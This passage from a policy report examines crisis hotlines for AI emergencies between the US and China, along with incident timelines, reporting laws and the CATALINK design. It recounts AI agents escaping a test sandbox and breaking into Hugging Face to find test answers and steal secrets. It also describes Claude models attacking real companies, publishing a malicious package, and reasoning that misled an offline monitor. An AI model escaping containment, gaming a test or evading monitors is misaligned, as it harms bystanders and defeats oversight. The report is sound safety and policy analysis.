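| Karson and Koh | Voluntary technical notifications | Diplomats, CAISI and the Chinese internet regulator | Civilian hosts; hostile state acts excluded |
| Godek and Elmgren | Shared definitions, procedures and reviews | Officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists | Separate subgroups and existing defense channels |
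| MacCarthy and Schonander | Exchange of testing and safety methods | Senior officials with technical experts | Not on their initial list |

The designs differ most on military AI. A purely civilian channel might never have carried a warning about the false intelligence report on a Chinese ship, because that report came from a military command. A channel that includes the armed forces would cover such cases but would probably be among the first things Beijing suspended in a quarrel over Taiwan.

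Open models are a problem for all four. Almost all Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. If someone in a third country used a modified Chinese model to attack American hospitals, the Chinese government might know less about the attack than the victims did, and it couldn't recall the model. At most, it could offer the developer's help in understanding how the model behaves.

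### What Beijing might ask in return

Skeptics in Washington worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh take this concern seriously, but argue that a government won't make such demands if it thinks it needs the channel as much as its rival does. They see signs of this belief in China. Xi has repeatedly called for systems to monitor technology and respond to emergencies, and the country's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

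The events of September give this answer some support. Greer had ruled out any discussion of chip controls, and China agreed to the channel within a week. The public texts show no concession. But the same summit produced tariff cuts and a two-month extension of the trade truce, and outsiders can't tell what the negotiators traded for what.

Agreeing to a channel was also easier because relations were good that month. Beijing has usually withheld contact later, after Washington did something it objected to, as when it refused a call over the balloon. The new chip restrictions might lead it to do so again. If China goes ahead with the AI exchange while protesting about chips, that will be better evidence for Karson and Koh's argument than the September agreement was.

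### What a warning gives away

A useful warning may also reveal a weakness. To explain how an AI system escaped, a government might have to describe the flaw that the system exploited, what it can do and what the company's monitoring missed. If the flaw still exists elsewhere, the receiver could use it. An American official who believes that Chinese firms are copying US models through distillation, with their government's knowledge, also won't be eager to tell Beijing that a model's weights have gone missing.

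Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even this. Karson and Koh's channel would likewise exclude intelligence, and because it is voluntary, the sender could always leave something out. These limits protect secrets but make the warning less useful. The network administrators who receive it need to know what to look for and how to stop it, and the most useful information may be the details of the flaw itself.

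The danger of leaks varies a lot between incidents. OpenAI has publicly disclosed that its model entered the Australian service, so a private message to the affected government at the time would have revealed little that the company didn't later reveal itself. The sender gains little by keeping such a case quiet for a few months, and if the victim finds the system first, an innocent explanation will be harder to believe. Warning another government about stolen weights is riskier, because a rival could learn from the warning that there was something valuable to look for. A government might reasonably send full details of an intrusion like the Australian one, but only a description of the attacks to expect when weights are stolen.

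### Talk in place of action

The channel could also let both governments look responsible while changing nothing. Ruhl warned in 2024 that diplomats would have to produce measures quickly to be more than a "talk shop". Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system was easy to achieve but that "little will change" in the competition. Companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage, and they have no part in the arrangement so far. When Trump agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

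Ruhl answers that a hotline is one layer of defense among several, and that governments should work hard to prevent incidents and still prepare for the ones they fail to prevent. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University adds that the two countries can set up an alert system before they trust each other, as long as they recognize that they share some vulnerabilities. He thinks named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

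Sun is right about what a channel needs, but the governments have yet to announce any of it. Without those things, the agreement does little to reduce danger and may still reduce the pressure to do more. Politicians and the public are the most likely to feel falsely reassured, since the officials who would have to use the channel know what is missing. The skeptics' point is therefore stronger against the channel as it stood in early December than against the idea of having one.

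Some American officials have the opposite fear, that talks with China will lead to too much action. Kratsios said the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". A voluntary channel between two governments falls well short of that, but his statement makes it less likely that Washington would accept the reporting penalties that Yuyuan Tantian suggested.

A final concern is that nobody in Beijing will answer. Ruhl acknowledges this and argues that China's record is a reason to work harder on a shared habit of using hotlines. This explains why the effort is worthwhile, but he offers no evidence that it will succeed. A more convincing argument is that the United States risks little by having the channel. If a warning goes unanswered, the country is roughly where it would have been without a channel, provided that officials don't wait for an answer before they try other routes.

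### Russia

Russia does not appear to have a comparable arrangement with the United States or China. Its reported talks with them concern limits on AI in nuclear arsenals. The closest equivalent is the 2013 cyber link, which an American official could use to ask Moscow about an intrusion by an unknown AI system without a new agreement. The 1971 duty to report unexplained incidents would apply only if the incident risked a nuclear detonation.

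The United States and China have agreed to exchange warnings about AI but have not yet said where to send them. The United States and Russia could add a form for AI incidents to the notices their nuclear centers already exchange, if they agreed on what it should contain.

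## How long an AI warning would take, step by step

An AI warning sent through any channel has to get through the same seven steps, from someone noticing the problem to leaders acting on the message. Past crises show how long most of the later steps took. The best evidence for the first two, noticing the problem and telling the government, comes from 2026. That year, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered other organizations' systems, and both companies published accounts with dates.

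### Noticing took days or months

In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have had no internet connection. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet at 12:06 a.m. UTC on July 8. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to look for the test's answers, and got the first secrets out at 4:38 a.m. on July 11. The alert that led OpenAI to discover them came at 12:03 p.m. on July 19, more than eight days after the break-in and eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet.

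The alert was about odd activity in OpenAI's own systems. Staff did not connect it with Hugging Face until July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account.

OpenAI had missed three earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet and use a software server as a message board for other agents. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic, but the staff on call traced it to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over the server. The responders rebuilt it, and testing resumed two days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI needed nearly eight weeks from late May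 to understand what was happening, although its alarms had worked.

The victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion sooner. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so at most five days after it began. Its AI tools had distinguished the attack from routine daily security alerts. But Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it or which model they ran on.

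Anthropic was slower than either, and it began looking only because of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on July 23, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, the earliest in April. The review missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for an outside evaluator. Anthropic could reach two of the three organizations affected in the first three cases, and neither had noticed anything, so for about three months nobody on either side could have sent a warning.

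| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Government could know | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 19–20 | By July 21 | July 21 |
| Three Claude incidents | From April | July 23–24 | By July 30 | July 30 |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |

### When the government finds out

The dates in the fourth column are the latest possible ones, because officials can read a company's public statements. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement a day after making the connection with Hugging Face, so the US government waited at most a day after OpenAI understood what had happened. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported on July 23 that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been briefed, but did not give the date of the briefing. Hugging Face had reported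 the attack to law enforcement by July 16, so some officials may have known about it before OpenAI did, without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI had a reason to hurry because its victim had already gone public. Anthropic found its first three incidents by a Friday, told the affected organizations the following Monday, and told the public that Thursday, six days after finding them.

Both companies disclosed voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

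KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are less certain, but they also think OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If thieves stole a model's weights, the company would apparently not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

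Even a prompt report would go to a state office, which would then have to tell Washington. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws limit what the state may pass on from companies' assessments of the models they use internally.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that Chinese AI rules call for "rapid reporting" of serious incidents, but it doesn't give a number of hours. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other network operators four. In principle, Beijing could hear from a Chinese victim within hours. It is less clear that a Chinese developer would have to report that its own agent had broken into someone else's network.

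All these deadlines start when someone learns of the incident, so even a one-hour rule would not have helped with the Claude incident in April. A government can shorten the wait by running tests itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 from its own testing of a Claude model.

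### Sending, answering and checking

Transmission is the quick part. In June 1967, Kosygin's messages usually reached Johnson within about 15 minutes. Reaching someone in Beijing has taken much longer. After the Hainan collision in 2001, the US ambassador took about 12 hours to reach someone there, and the goal under the rules for the Defense Telephone Link is only to hold a call within 48 hours.

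There is hardly any evidence on how long a government would take to believe an AI warning. The closest case is the contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face on July 20. OpenAI told Hugging Face which stolen credentials it had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's records. Because each company held part of the evidence, they established the connection that day without having to trust each other's claims. Two rival governments could compare records the same way, but they would first have to agree to share them.

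The receiver also needs the tools to check the warning. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would normally take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model it could run on its own machines. An investigating agency without a suitable model ready could lose days.

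Acting on an alert also takes time. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of one of the machines the software server ran on. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

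The table gives the quickest and slowest times for each step. The historical figures come from the crises described earlier.

| Step | Quickest | Slowest | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 days at most, by the victim | About 7 months | Hugging Face; Anthropic |
| Telling the government | 1 day at most | 6 days at most | OpenAI; Anthropic |
| Deciding what to send | About 2 hours | More than 8 hours | The *Liberty* message and Kosygin's ceasefire reply, 1967 |
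| Transmission | 2 minutes | More than 11 hours | Hotline, 1967; embassy cable, 1962 |
| Reaching the right person | 5 minutes | A week | Washington, 1967; Beijing, 1999 |
| Believing it | Same day | Unknown | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Acting on it | 5½ hours to begin | 2 days to finish | OpenAI; Tom's Hardware |

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

A warning can also arrive in plenty of time and never reach the people who need it. On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The Russian Foreign Ministry had known about the planned launch for weeks, but the notice got lost inside the Russian government. An AI warning is unlikely to arrive any earlier than that notice did, and the sender in 1995 had no failure to admit and no reason to lie.

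The radar crews saw an unexpected rocket climbing like a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have reached Russia within minutes, so President Yeltsin and his commanders had very little time to judge what the rocket was. The alarm ended when they saw it was flying away from Russia. It came down near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch. The notice sent weeks before the launch gave Yeltsin no extra time, so he had to rely on his radars.

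In an AI emergency, network administrators at a power company, a hospital or a cloud provider would be in the position of the radar crews. A diplomat who receives a list of suspicious addresses would have to get it to them, perhaps through a ministry, a regulator and a head office. OpenAI had a similar problem inside a single company, when the people who responded in July didn't draw on what one team had seen in May.

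### A campaign that lasts two weeks

Suppose an American company's agents get into a Chinese cloud provider and keep spreading for 14 days unless somebody removes them. Some run on outside machines that the company can't switch off, so the Chinese provider has to help. In the table, the first column of times uses OpenAI's actual delay in July, and the second assumes the company notices within an hour. The remaining figures are the same in both columns.

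| Step | Noticing as in July 2026 | Noticing within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 9 days (July 11 to 20) | 1 hour (assumed) |
| Telling the government | 1 day (OpenAI) | 1 day (OpenAI) |
| Deciding and drafting | 6 hours (assumed) | 6 hours (assumed) |
| Transmission | 7 minutes (*Liberty* message) | 7 minutes (*Liberty* message) |
| Reaching the right person | 12 hours (Hainan) | 12 hours (Hainan) |
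| Believing it | 1 day (assumed) | 1 day (assumed) |
| Acting on it | 2 days (Hugging Face) | 2 days (Hugging Face) |
| Total | 13.8 days | 4.8 days |

With July's delay in noticing, the right person in China reads the warning late on the eleventh day, and the provider finishes its work just as the campaign ends anyway. If the campaign is noticed quickly, the provider finishes before the end of the fifth day and prevents more than nine days of damage. A faster line would not noticeably change either total.

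The assumption about noticing has some basis, but it is untested in a real emergency. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up worrying behavior. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the test. That rule should prevent a repeat of June 27, when staff investigated and let the test run. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

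Monitors can be fooled, however. Anthropic's new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the most worrying incident when Anthropic tested them on records of its own incidents. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that the whole thing was a simulation. But Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behavior.

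An American reporting deadline could delay a warning longer than a Chinese refusal to talk like Jiang Zemin's in 1999. If the Chinese side took the full 48 hours that the DTL rules suggest for a call, the faster total would rise from 4.8 days to 6.3. A week of silence, like the one after the Belgrade bombing, would raise it to 11.3 days, which is still within the two weeks. If the company instead waited the full 72 hours that New York's law allows, the total would be 6.8 days. If it used all 15 days that California allows, the total would be 18.8 days, and the warning would come too late to be useful even though the company had noticed within the hour.

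All of this assumes that Beijing believes the warning within a day, which is the least certain figure in the table. If Beijing suspected a trick, it might never act on the warning.

### An attack that spreads in minutes

The historical benchmark for how fast malicious software can spread is Slammer, a self-copying program, or worm, that attacked servers running Microsoft database software on January 25, 2003. David Moore and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet. It infected at least 75,000 in all.

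Going from one machine to 75,000 takes a little over 16 doublings, or about two minutes and 20 seconds at the initial rate. In practice the worm took longer because its own traffic clogged the networks. The congestion put cash machines out of service and led to cancelled flights, even though the worm carried no instructions to destroy anything.

No message between capitals could have kept up with the Slammer worm. Even if a government's own staff had noticed it after one minute and the leader had decided to write immediately, the message would have taken another 11 minutes at the best times from 1967: four to send once approved, two for transmission and five to get to the other leader. After those 12 minutes, Slammer had already reached nearly all the computers it would infect, and nobody would yet have checked the message or acted on it.

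The AI intrusions of 2026 were much slower than Slammer. OpenAI's agents needed nearly 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server process to administrator-level control in several groups of servers, and the test runs in which Claude broke into real systems took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Slammer was fast because it was tiny and used one known flaw in thousands of similar machines. Agents that look for a new way into each target take longer because they have to work it out as they go.

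But an agent can also write and release code that keeps spreading without the agent's involvement. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. A more popular package, or one that copied itself, would have spread further in that time.

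### Warnings that are still useful when they are late

If governments warn each other before something risky happens, the slowness of the later steps matters much less. Russia gave notice of the Oreshnik launch in 2024 only half an hour ahead, but the Americans then knew what they were about to see. AI tests are scheduled too. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, it had just found that agents had taken over one of its servers. A message that day, with the addresses from which the agents might appear, would have come four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI didn't regard the restart as dangerous. A company would need a rule for such cases, such as telling the government before it repeats any test in which agents have broken through a barrier.

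During a long campaign, a late request for help can still limit the damage, because what intruders leave behind can be used again. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a stolen key and some code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access that the first group had obtained six days before. Someone who knew about the key could have disabled it at any time in those six days. A list of stolen passwords, hidden accounts and altered files may therefore be worth sending even weeks after an attack. Anthropic's notices came months late for some victims, but the two organizations it reached could still begin repairs.

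A government trying to prevent retaliation by explaining an attack usually has more time than the attack's speed suggests. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack. He expected officials to give the attackers a threat-group name and "eventually" respond with an indictment or sanctions. In December 2016, Washington announced its response to Russian election interference, nearly five months after it first privately warned Moscow. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, an American explanation on July 20 would probably have reached Beijing before it had decided how to respond.

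US and Chinese security experts quoted in The Jerusalem Post think that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The fastest of Kosygin's messages took eight minutes to reach Johnson, and nobody had to diagnose a technical fault before sending it.

A hurried explanation may also be wrong. On July 30, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the model. Six weeks later it withdrew much of this explanation because further study had convinced it that the models had pursued their task recklessly and ignored strong evidence that the targets were real. If Washington had passed the July version to Beijing as established fact, the September correction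 would have looked like evidence of a failed cover-up.

Presentation slides on reporting practice in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warn against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. When a quick report would interfere with stopping the incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and a full report later. This approach would also suit messages between governments. The first notice could give the times, addresses and systems affected, which a company can read from its logs, and a later report could give the reasons. Arnold and Llerena would allow more time for reporting events like the Hugging Face break-in, since their main concern is that American officials learn from them, but a foreign government whose networks contained the agents would want the warning sooner.

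### Responding at machine speed

One objection is that people are too slow, so only automatic or pre-agreed responses can work. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) quotes a warning that organizations no longer have time to detect and investigate an attack before it does damage. Chris Krebs, who ran the US cybersecurity agency CISA in Trump's first term, told Axios that every organization should know whether it can spot an AI in its network and shut it down fast. OpenAI wants safeguards that act as fast as the agents do, and it is building a system to end tests automatically if the staff on call don't respond.

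The objection is correct for something like Slammer. A patch for the flaw had been available for six months, and machines that had it were safe however fast the worm spread. The objection also has force in slower cases. An automatic stop on July 19 could have prevented the five and a half hours in which OpenAI's agents were reading secrets. A government or company can apply patches and set up automatic stops on its own networks without asking a rival for anything.

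Automatic defenses can be turned against their owners, though. Automation helped when PyPI's security systems removed Claude's malicious package without human help, but 15 systems had already run it. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically installed new packages to check them for malware. Running the package exposed the company's credentials, which Claude used to get further into its systems.

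Automatic counterattacks would be far more dangerous. In July the agents sent their traffic through another customer's program at Modal, a cloud company, and through a public website that takes screenshots of web pages. They passed commands to the captured servers through a public data page on Hugging Face itself. A system that struck back at the apparent source would have hit bystanders, and possibly the victim. If the bystanders had been in China, Beijing would have seen an American attack on Chinese companies and had no reason to think a machine had chosen the targets. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The July case is a good reason to extend that rule to any response that reaches into someone else's network.

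Governments could still agree on some responses in advance. Each might accept, for instance, that the other will cut connections, isolate its own machines and shut down its own agents without consultation, and that none of this is a hostile act. But false alarms would trigger the same steps. An unnecessary pause might only interrupt an AI company's experiment, but a hospital or power company that disconnects itself by mistake could do more harm than the intruder would have done. An attacker who knew the trigger could also set it off on purpose. Automatic steps are therefore easiest to justify when they are simple to reverse, such as stopping a test or blocking an address for an hour. If they contain the system for a few days, a warning that takes 4.8 days could still arrive in time.

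## Keeping the line working and the message believable

The estimate of 4.8 days assumed that the line worked and that the Chinese government believed the warning within a day. But the attack that prompted the warning might also disrupt the line, and officials who receive an intact message may still doubt who sent it or whether it is true.

### What a crisis line shares with the public internet

A crisis line can have its own terminals and encryption and still run through the same undersea cable as ordinary email. It may also depend on a commercial satellite, the local power grid, and chips and software found in millions of other machines. Governments don't publish how their hotlines are wired, so outsiders can't tell how separate they are from these shared systems.

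*Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (Wehsener and Mishra, 2023) summarizes a London workshop with participants from the United States, Russia, China and several other countries. Officials use messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal as an unofficial backchannel. These apps encrypt messages in transit, but the bigger worry at the workshop was the personal phone at each end, because an intruder who controls the phone can read a message before the app encrypts it.

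An AI-run cyberattack could overload public networks, as the Slammer worm did in 2003, or shut down the computers that manage them. It could also leave everything running and secretly read or alter the traffic. That may be the worst case, because officials are unlikely to switch to a backup when the main line seems fine. OpenAI's agents stole passwords and keys in July 2026, and an intruder with an official's password could read an alert while colleagues were still drafting it.

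Separate circuits protect a line against overload, but they don't help if the terminals are compromised. Simple hardware reduces that risk. A machine that only sends and receives short texts needs far less software than a phone, so an intruder has fewer flaws to find and specialists have a realistic chance of checking all the code.

Backup radio avoids the cables and telephone exchanges. The computer scientist Matt Blaze notes that shortwave signals cover a wide area, receivers are easy to buy, and listeners can fairly easily tell where a signal comes from. Jamming can block radio, but it requires a transmitter, which an AI system loose in computer networks might not control.

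Radio's drawback is its low capacity. Over a link that carried 300 bits a second, a 300-word warning (about 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits) would take just under a minute to send, but a 10-megabyte file of network logs would take about three days. The sender could instead encrypt the file, leave it on any server the other government can reach, and radio only its fingerprint, a short string computed from the contents. Changing even one character of the file would change the fingerprint, so the receiver could check that nobody had tampered with it. A typical fingerprint is 256 bits and would take less than a second to send.

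Translation may introduce another shared dependency. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) reports on a workshop where someone with experience at the American risk reduction center described its technical work, and the discussion covered efforts to use AI tools to monitor threats and improve translation. If such a tool ran on a commercial cloud service, the center could receive an alert over a secure line and then need the public internet to read it. A human translator on duty would avoid this.

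### The CATALINK design

CATALINK, a project run by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), is a proposed hotline for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The founding report, the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), argues that commercial networks alone would not be enough in a nuclear war, because their builders put efficiency ahead of survival. CATALINK would supplement existing hotlines and create links where none exist.

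The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* describes three parts. The Puck is a small computer for writing, encrypting and reading messages. The Broker chooses a route for each message. The Resilient Omni Frequency Crisis Communications System (ROCCS) is a mesh network, in which each device passes messages to the next and traffic finds a way around any device that fails. A message would travel roughly like this:

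1. Long before a crisis, the two governments meet in person and exchange secret encryption keys.
2. When one leader needs to write, someone starts the Puck, proves their identity with a password and a physical security key, and types the message.
3. The Puck encrypts the text and hands it to the Broker. If the normal networks are working, the Broker uses them.
4. If they aren't, the message goes through ROCCS, perhaps by radio from ship to ship.
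5. The receiving Puck decrypts the message and only then returns a read receipt.

According to the founding report, all this would take about ten minutes, including a first translation, if the receiving operator is ready. That is only a little faster than the Moscow–Washington hotline usually was in 1967, so CATALINK's main advantage would be that it keeps working under attack. Leaders could save time by storing standard messages that both sides had translated in advance. An obvious one for AI emergencies would be "One of our systems is acting without our authorization."

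The designers also want governments to be able to trust the machines without trusting each other. The plans are public, and each government would build its own Pucks from parts it chose. The processor would use an open design that a country could manufacture at home. The software would be built around seL4, a small operating system core whose programmers have mathematically proved that it does what its specification says. Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, designed the encryption. *Security Through Simplicity* (Grosse 2020) describes the aim in its summary as a system that can resist well-funded, skilled attackers but is simple enough for suspicious rivals to review.

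ROCCS would run all the time, partly because emergency equipment that sits idle tends to fail when it is needed. Constant encrypted traffic would also hide when two leaders start writing to each other. If traffic appeared only in emergencies, an eavesdropper could tell that something was wrong without decrypting any messages.

Accounts of the project's progress differ. The European Leadership Network, a partner of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), has said that CATALINK is past the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. Grosse publishes his working code under the name n2vi. According to n2vi's *hotline*, the code has exchanged a few messages but is "a long way" from a product for real use. In 2026 IST still called CATALINK a blueprint. So the device exists as a rough software prototype, and the worldwide network is still a plan. IST says Switzerland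 and Germany have agreed to support the work through 2027.

The network is also the part with the least evidence behind it. The founding report notes that a wireless mesh was the only network available in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, and that another helped at the World Trade Center site after the September 11 attacks. Those networks covered parts of cities, whereas a mesh across the Pacific would need ships or other relays in the right places at all times, and governments would have to share the cost of maintaining them.

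Most AI emergencies wouldn't require ROCCS, which is meant to survive nuclear explosions. An AI system that had stolen officials' passwords would leave satellites and radio transmitters physically intact. The founding report briefly mentions a closer match, in which a company's emergency team has had its own network and passwords compromised. Such a team mainly needs clean devices and keys that the intruder has never seen. Two governments could get both from the Puck without waiting for ROCCS.

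To use CATALINK for AI emergencies, governments would have to change who has access to it. Grosse wants to reserve it for heads of government and their official successors, because any doubt about who speaks for a country would defeat its purpose. This makes sense for ending a nuclear war, but a report about a runaway AI system should go first to a duty officer who can get it to specialists. Wehsener and Mishra found that some London participants wanted military commanders to have the system too. Grosse's license lets anyone reuse the designs, so Washington and Beijing could build a separate AI line with its own keys.

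Other participants wanted to modernize existing hotlines before building anything like CATALINK. They also asked whether CATALINK was meant to solve a technical problem or a political one. Better equipment would not have changed Beijing's decision to refuse a US call in 2023.

### Checking who sent the message

Technical failures can create suspicion. In a February 2026 exercise in Geneva, players managed a crisis among four fictional nuclear-armed countries after damage to undersea cables cut the internet and secure military lines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) reports that as more systems failed, the players could no longer tell deliberate deception from accidental faults. They tried communicating through social media and public speeches, but these messages were hard to trust. Go-betweens could vouch for a message but might take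 too long. This was one exercise with invented countries, but an AI attack on communications could easily cause the same confusion.

The key tapes on the Moscow–Washington hotline solved much of the problem of verifying the sender, because a message that decrypted into sensible text almost certainly came from someone with a copy of the tape. According to Crypto Museum, the method is completely secure only if the key is truly random, is at least as long as the message, is used only once, and exists in only two copies, which the operators destroy after use.

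The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Matt Blaze on OTP Radio Stations*, objects that a one-time pad replaces the problem of protecting a message with the problem of delivering a key. A one-megabyte file needs a one-megabyte key, which somebody has to carry to the other country and guard. That is manageable for short letters between leaders but awkward for technical logs.

One-time tapes also don't protect a message from being altered in transit. An intruder who correctly guessed part of the wording could change those characters without knowing the key. CATALINK would use modern ciphers that prevent this and need only a short key. The sender's device combines the key with the message to produce a tag, a short code sent with the text. The receiver's device repeats the calculation, and if anyone has altered the message, the tags won't match. Each message also needs a serial number, or an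 intruder could record a genuine warning and send it again a month later.

Because the system uses pre-shared keys, two governments must meet to exchange them before they can start using it. If an AI emergency involved a third country, they couldn't add it to the line the same day. The keys also show only that a message came from the right device. If someone had stolen the Puck and its password, or taken over the computer where officials wrote the text, they could send a false message with a valid tag.

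Recognizing a caller's voice used to offer another kind of proof. Software can now imitate a voice from recordings, which are plentiful for presidents and ministers, so an impostor no longer needs to be a good mimic. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a Russian prankster who posed as the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, on a call with Andrzej Duda, then president of Poland. It counts the call as a deepfake, although a good mimic could have managed it without software.

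An encrypted voice line is less vulnerable, because an impostor would also need access to one of its terminals. The danger is greater when officials fall back on whatever telephone works. The 2015 rules for the US–China Defense Telephone Link (DTL) let the two ministries choose an ordinary, unsecured telephone for a crisis call. An impostor could then call and sound exactly like the defense secretary. A cautious Chinese officer might hang up on the real secretary, and a government that regretted a promise could claim that its minister had never made the call.

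In such cases, the receiver can hang up and call back on a number that the two governments exchanged earlier. This stops a caller who has faked the number on the screen, but not an intruder who controls the telephone exchange and can redirect the call. Officials could guard against that by sending a code word over a separate encrypted text link and asking the person on the phone to repeat it.

Regular tests show that the circuit works, that the encryption keys match and that somebody is on duty. If a line is tested every hour, a missed test gives both sides a reason to check for trouble before an emergency. An intruder who controls a terminal could still let the tests through and then block or change a real message. Occasional tests with unexpected questions, answered by a person and confirmed over a second line, would make that harder.

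### The case for text

Ruhl takes the 1963 hotline, a text link, as a model for an AI line but doesn't say whether the new line should carry text or voice. His example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea suggests text would be better. The Chinese military would need the drone's position, its markings and the time of the last contact, and an interpreter could easily get a digit wrong over the telephone. A written message gives everyone the same figures, and a Chinese officer could forward it to a radar crew without retelling it. Text also works on slow backup links and can't be faked with a cloned voice.

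Acknowledging receipt would help a good deal and take little effort. The sender in Washington would know within minutes whether to wait or try another route. With the DTL, it may take a day to find out whether anyone will talk. Since a receipt commits China to nothing, a Chinese duty officer could send one without waiting for the leadership to agree on a policy. If even that seemed too risky, a machine could send the receipt automatically, as the Puck would. A receipt doesn't guarantee cooperation, as the Americans found when a Chinese ship seized their underwater drone in 2016.

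The main objection to text is that it loses tone and invites delay. "Comrade Kosygin" looked like mockery in 1967, and a friendly voice might have prevented the confusion. Leaders can also put off replying to a written message while advisers argue about every word, as both governments sometimes did that year. On the telephone, a listener can ask a question and get an answer in seconds, which matters when neither side yet understands what the AI system is doing.

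The delay isn't always harmful. Miller points out that speed can be dangerous when leaders are acting in haste, and that some ambiguity can help a government back down without embarrassment. A hotline between leaders may also leave out officials whose information would have changed the answer. For AI incidents, it would be sensible to send a short text first and hold a call between specialists soon afterward. The specialists would have the addresses and times in front of them, and the text could include the code word for the call.

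### How much a claim of accident should count

A message that really does come from the other government may still be false. Miller warns that a hostile government could use a hotline to mislead and to prepare a surprise. A government that finds a foreign AI system in its networks, and is told it was an accident, therefore has to judge how far to believe the claim. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, that depends on how likely an accident seemed before the message arrived, and on how much more likely the other government would be to send the message if it were true than if it were false.

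Suppose Chinese officials think it equally likely that an American intrusion was accidental or deliberate. They expect Washington to claim an accident with probability 0.9 if it was one, and with probability 0.6 if it wasn't. After receiving the claim, they should believe in an accident with probability

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The message has barely helped, because a guilty government would probably have sent it too. Now suppose the claim comes with technical evidence that an honest government could supply 0.9 of the time and a deceiver only 0.1 of the time. The result is

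(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

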